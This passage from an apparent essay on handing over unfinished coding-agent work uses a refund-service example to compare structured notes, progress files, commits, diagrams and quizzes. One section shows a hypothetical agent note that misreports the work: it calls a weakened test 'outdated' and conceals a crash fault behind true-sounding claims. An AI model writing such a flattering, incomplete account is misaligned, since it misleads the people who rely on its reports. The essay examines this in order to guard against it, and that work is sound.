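| Reasons | Each refund has an identifier so that the service can refuse repeats. The old test failed on a retry that seemed legitimate. | Agent |
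| Rejected approach | Refusing a second refund of the same amount to the same customer within a day. This would block a customer who returns two identical shirts. | Agent |
| Checks | The full test suite ran after the last edit: 41 of 43 passed. | Test log |
| Cause of the failures | The sample orders in both tests probably lack identifiers. | Agent, unconfirmed |
| Doubts | The code pays before it records the identifier. A crash between the two steps might lead to a second payment. No test covers this. | Agent, from reading the code |
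| Side effects | One new table in the shared test database. Three refunds in the provider's test system. | Command log |
| How to undo | Restore the 6 files, delete the script and remove the table. | Agent, untried |
| Next step | Restore the strict test, then write one that stops the service just after it pays. | Agent |

This takes a minute or two to read and points the successor to the fault. The successor would still have to confirm the fault and work out the repair, including the "pending" record and the check with the provider.

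The agent can write the useful entry under "Doubts" only if it noticed the danger. An agent that noticed would probably have fixed the problem unless it ran out of time or money. If it never noticed, it can't report the crash in any format, though the entry about the edited test might still make a careful reader suspicious.

### How a fluent note can hide the fault

An agent that believed its work was nearly finished might have left this instead:

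> I fixed the duplicate refunds. Every refund now has its own identifier, and the service checks it before contacting the payment provider, so a repeated request can't pay a customer twice. I updated one outdated test to allow for retries. Of 43 tests, 41 pass, and the other two only need new sample data. The next step is to update the sample data and merge.

This note is shorter and more pleasant to read than the table, and much of it is true. The service does check the identifier before it contacts the provider, but it saves the identifier only after paying, so the crash fault is still there. A reader who opens the code to confirm the note will find the check in the right place and may stop before noticing the fault.

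The word "outdated" makes weakening the test sound like routine cleanup. If the successor follows the suggested next step, they will work on the sample data, soon get all 43 tests to pass, and feel that they have confirmed the rest. As with misdescribed pull requests, comparing the note with the list of changed files wouldn't reveal the problem, because the note mentions the right parts of the code.

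A successor with no note might have done better, because they would have had to work out how the service blocks repeats and might have noticed the order while doing so. Gemma's results with notes on unfinished tasks are consistent with this kind of harm, though the differences were only one or two tasks out of 110.

### Separating recorded facts from claims

The "Source" column in the longer note is meant to limit this danger. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 developers and designers, who questioned whether agent-written summaries were reliable and preferred accounts based on actions they could observe. But people don't always act on such doubts. In one of the paper's examples, a user found three errors in a diagram of a run, read the details of each, and then learned the underlying cause from a summary at the end of the run.

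Software should record which lines changed, which commands ran and when, and what they printed, in a part of the note that the agent can't edit. The agent's reasons for a change, its explanation of a failure and any statement that the work is complete are claims. They may well be correct, but the successor should confirm them in the code, as Brooks's readers do with their guesses about a program.

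A recorded fact can still mislead, as the count of passing tests does here, so a program should list edited tests next to the results. KC and Budathoki's notes also labeled the state of the work, for example as "unresolved; needs completion". In ordinary work, a program could base such a label only on the project's existing tests, so it would label the refund change as finished once the sample data was fixed.

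Claims are easier to check when each links to a line of code or a step in the trace. The claim that a repeated request can't pay twice should link to a test that would fail if the claim were false. No such test exists for a crash, and the successor would see from the missing link that one needs to be written.

The reasons for an agent's decisions are the hardest claims to verify, because a model that writes the note after the run has to infer them from the log. An agent can reduce this problem by writing down its reason when it makes each important decision, although this record is still only the agent's own account.

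### Stopping points and small commits

Parnin's *Programmer Interrupted* cites research that found people cope better with an interruption if they can first reach a good stopping point. Interruptions are particularly harmful when programmers are editing several places at once or tracing how data moves through the code. The harm comes from forgetting, so the finding applies only loosely to an agent whose trace survives. But an edit left half-finished across several files is awkward for any successor.

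A test result is a natural point for a handover, and waiting for one seems worthwhile mainly if the note includes it. KC and Budathoki stopped the agent twice on each of the 75 tasks, once after its first edit to the source code and again after the next test result. When successors had structured notes, waiting for the test result raised the number of tasks they solved from 37 to 41 for Qwen, from 30 to 37 for Gemma and from 32 to 38 for Devstral. When they had only the code, the numbers changed by just one to three tasks, and two of the three successors did slightly worse after the wait. The researchers didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

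The case for small commits is mostly inference. If an agent commits after each step with a short explanation, its successor gets small diffs in the order the work happened, much like the chronological snippets that developers in DeLine and Parnin's study preferred. The successor can also go back to the last good version instead of discarding everything. In the refund change, separate commits might show that the agent added the payment call several steps before the record, or that it changed the test right after the test failed.

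Too many commits could be as tiring to read as a trace. Parnin and Rugaber warn that replaying several days of changes can overwhelm a programmer, and suggest grouping events into episodes. One of their patterns consists of the setting, the problem, the investigation and the solution.

### Progress files and reminders

A progress file is a document that the agent updates while it works, usually in the same folder as the code. The agent records its reasons and rejected approaches when they matter, which is an advantage over a note written at the end. The file also remains available if the agent's session can't be recovered. KC and Budathoki tested only notes written after the run had stopped, so their results don't show whether a progress file is worth the extra updating.

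The main risk is that the file goes out of date. If the agent planned to record each refund before paying it but then paid first, a file that still contains the plan is worse than no file. The file should therefore list plans separately from completed work, and each entry should name the commit it describes. A program can regenerate the list of changed files and the test results after every run. The file should also stay short enough to read in a few minutes, so that the successor doesn't have another trace to work through.

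Even an accurate file doesn't help if nobody opens it, so some programmers leave a deliberate compile error instead of a comment. An agent could leave something less disruptive, a failing test that stops the refund service after it pays. The test would be hard to overlook, and many teams don't allow anyone to merge code while a test is failing. It could still get in the way of other work on the same code, a drawback Parnin and Rugaber mention for compile errors. A team can avoid that by keeping the test on the unfinished branch.

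### A map of the project

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagram that divides a project into up to eight parts by function and connects them with labeled arrows. The diagram updates as the agent works and highlights what has changed. Sixteen developers used an agent for three tasks that built on one another, eight with the diagram and a chat, and eight with the chat alone. They then answered questions about the project, which they could still look at.

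The diagram made little difference to how well people understood the features they had built, with median scores of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16, but it may have changed what they understood. Each group earned 44 points in total on the comprehension questions. The diagram group earned 37 for explaining how parts were related and 7 for finding exact places in the code, while the chat group earned 27 and 17. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance.

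Developers with the diagram also kept a steadier pace. The later tasks took them a median of 0.4 minutes longer than the first, compared with 4.5 minutes for the chat group. This is the clearest difference in the study, but the researchers hadn't planned to look for it.

Knowing how parts are related would help with the refund service, where the payment call and the record may be in different files. But an arrow from "refunds" to "payment provider" doesn't show which step comes first. Both groups did poorly on questions about the order in which code runs, with medians of 0.5 and 0 out of 2 points. The diagram also shows where a change is but not why the agent made it, and it may contain mistakes because an AI model draws it.

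The developers with the diagram trusted the agent slightly less, which may be healthy. All eight still admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. Chou and colleagues illustrate their design with a hypothetical developer who takes over an unfamiliar expense tracker, but the participants in their study had all directed the agent themselves.

### Explainers, quizzes and simulations

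Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, describes a different approach, borrowed from teaching. After an agent finishes some work, Litt has it write an explainer that covers the existing system, then the idea behind the change, and then the code in a sensible order. Litt reads the explainer first and then the ordinary diff. The explainer ends with a five-question quiz, and Litt doesn't send code to other people without passing it.

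This is one person's practice, and Litt reports no measurements. Still, the quiz can show people that they understand less than they thought, and it slows them down when it would be easy to merge.

Its weakness is that the agent writes both the explanation and the questions. If the agent thinks checking the identifier is enough, it will ask how the service recognizes a repeated request, and the successor will answer correctly but learn nothing about the crash. The team can correct for this by adding a few questions that apply to any payment code, such as what the customer receives if the service stops after each step. The successor should answer those from the code, because the agent's answer could contain the same mistake.

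Litt also asks agents to build small interactive tools. One let Litt step through a program and watch its internal state. Another provided a series of buttons for moving a website to a new framework and showed the old and new sites side by side. For the refund service, an agent could build a page with a button that crashes the service at any point and a counter that shows how much the customer has received. Someone who pressed the button after the payment and then resent the request would see the counter go up twice. The page has to run the service's real code to show this. If the agent mistakenly believed that the code records the refund before paying it, a simulation based on the agent's description would do the same and show only one refund.
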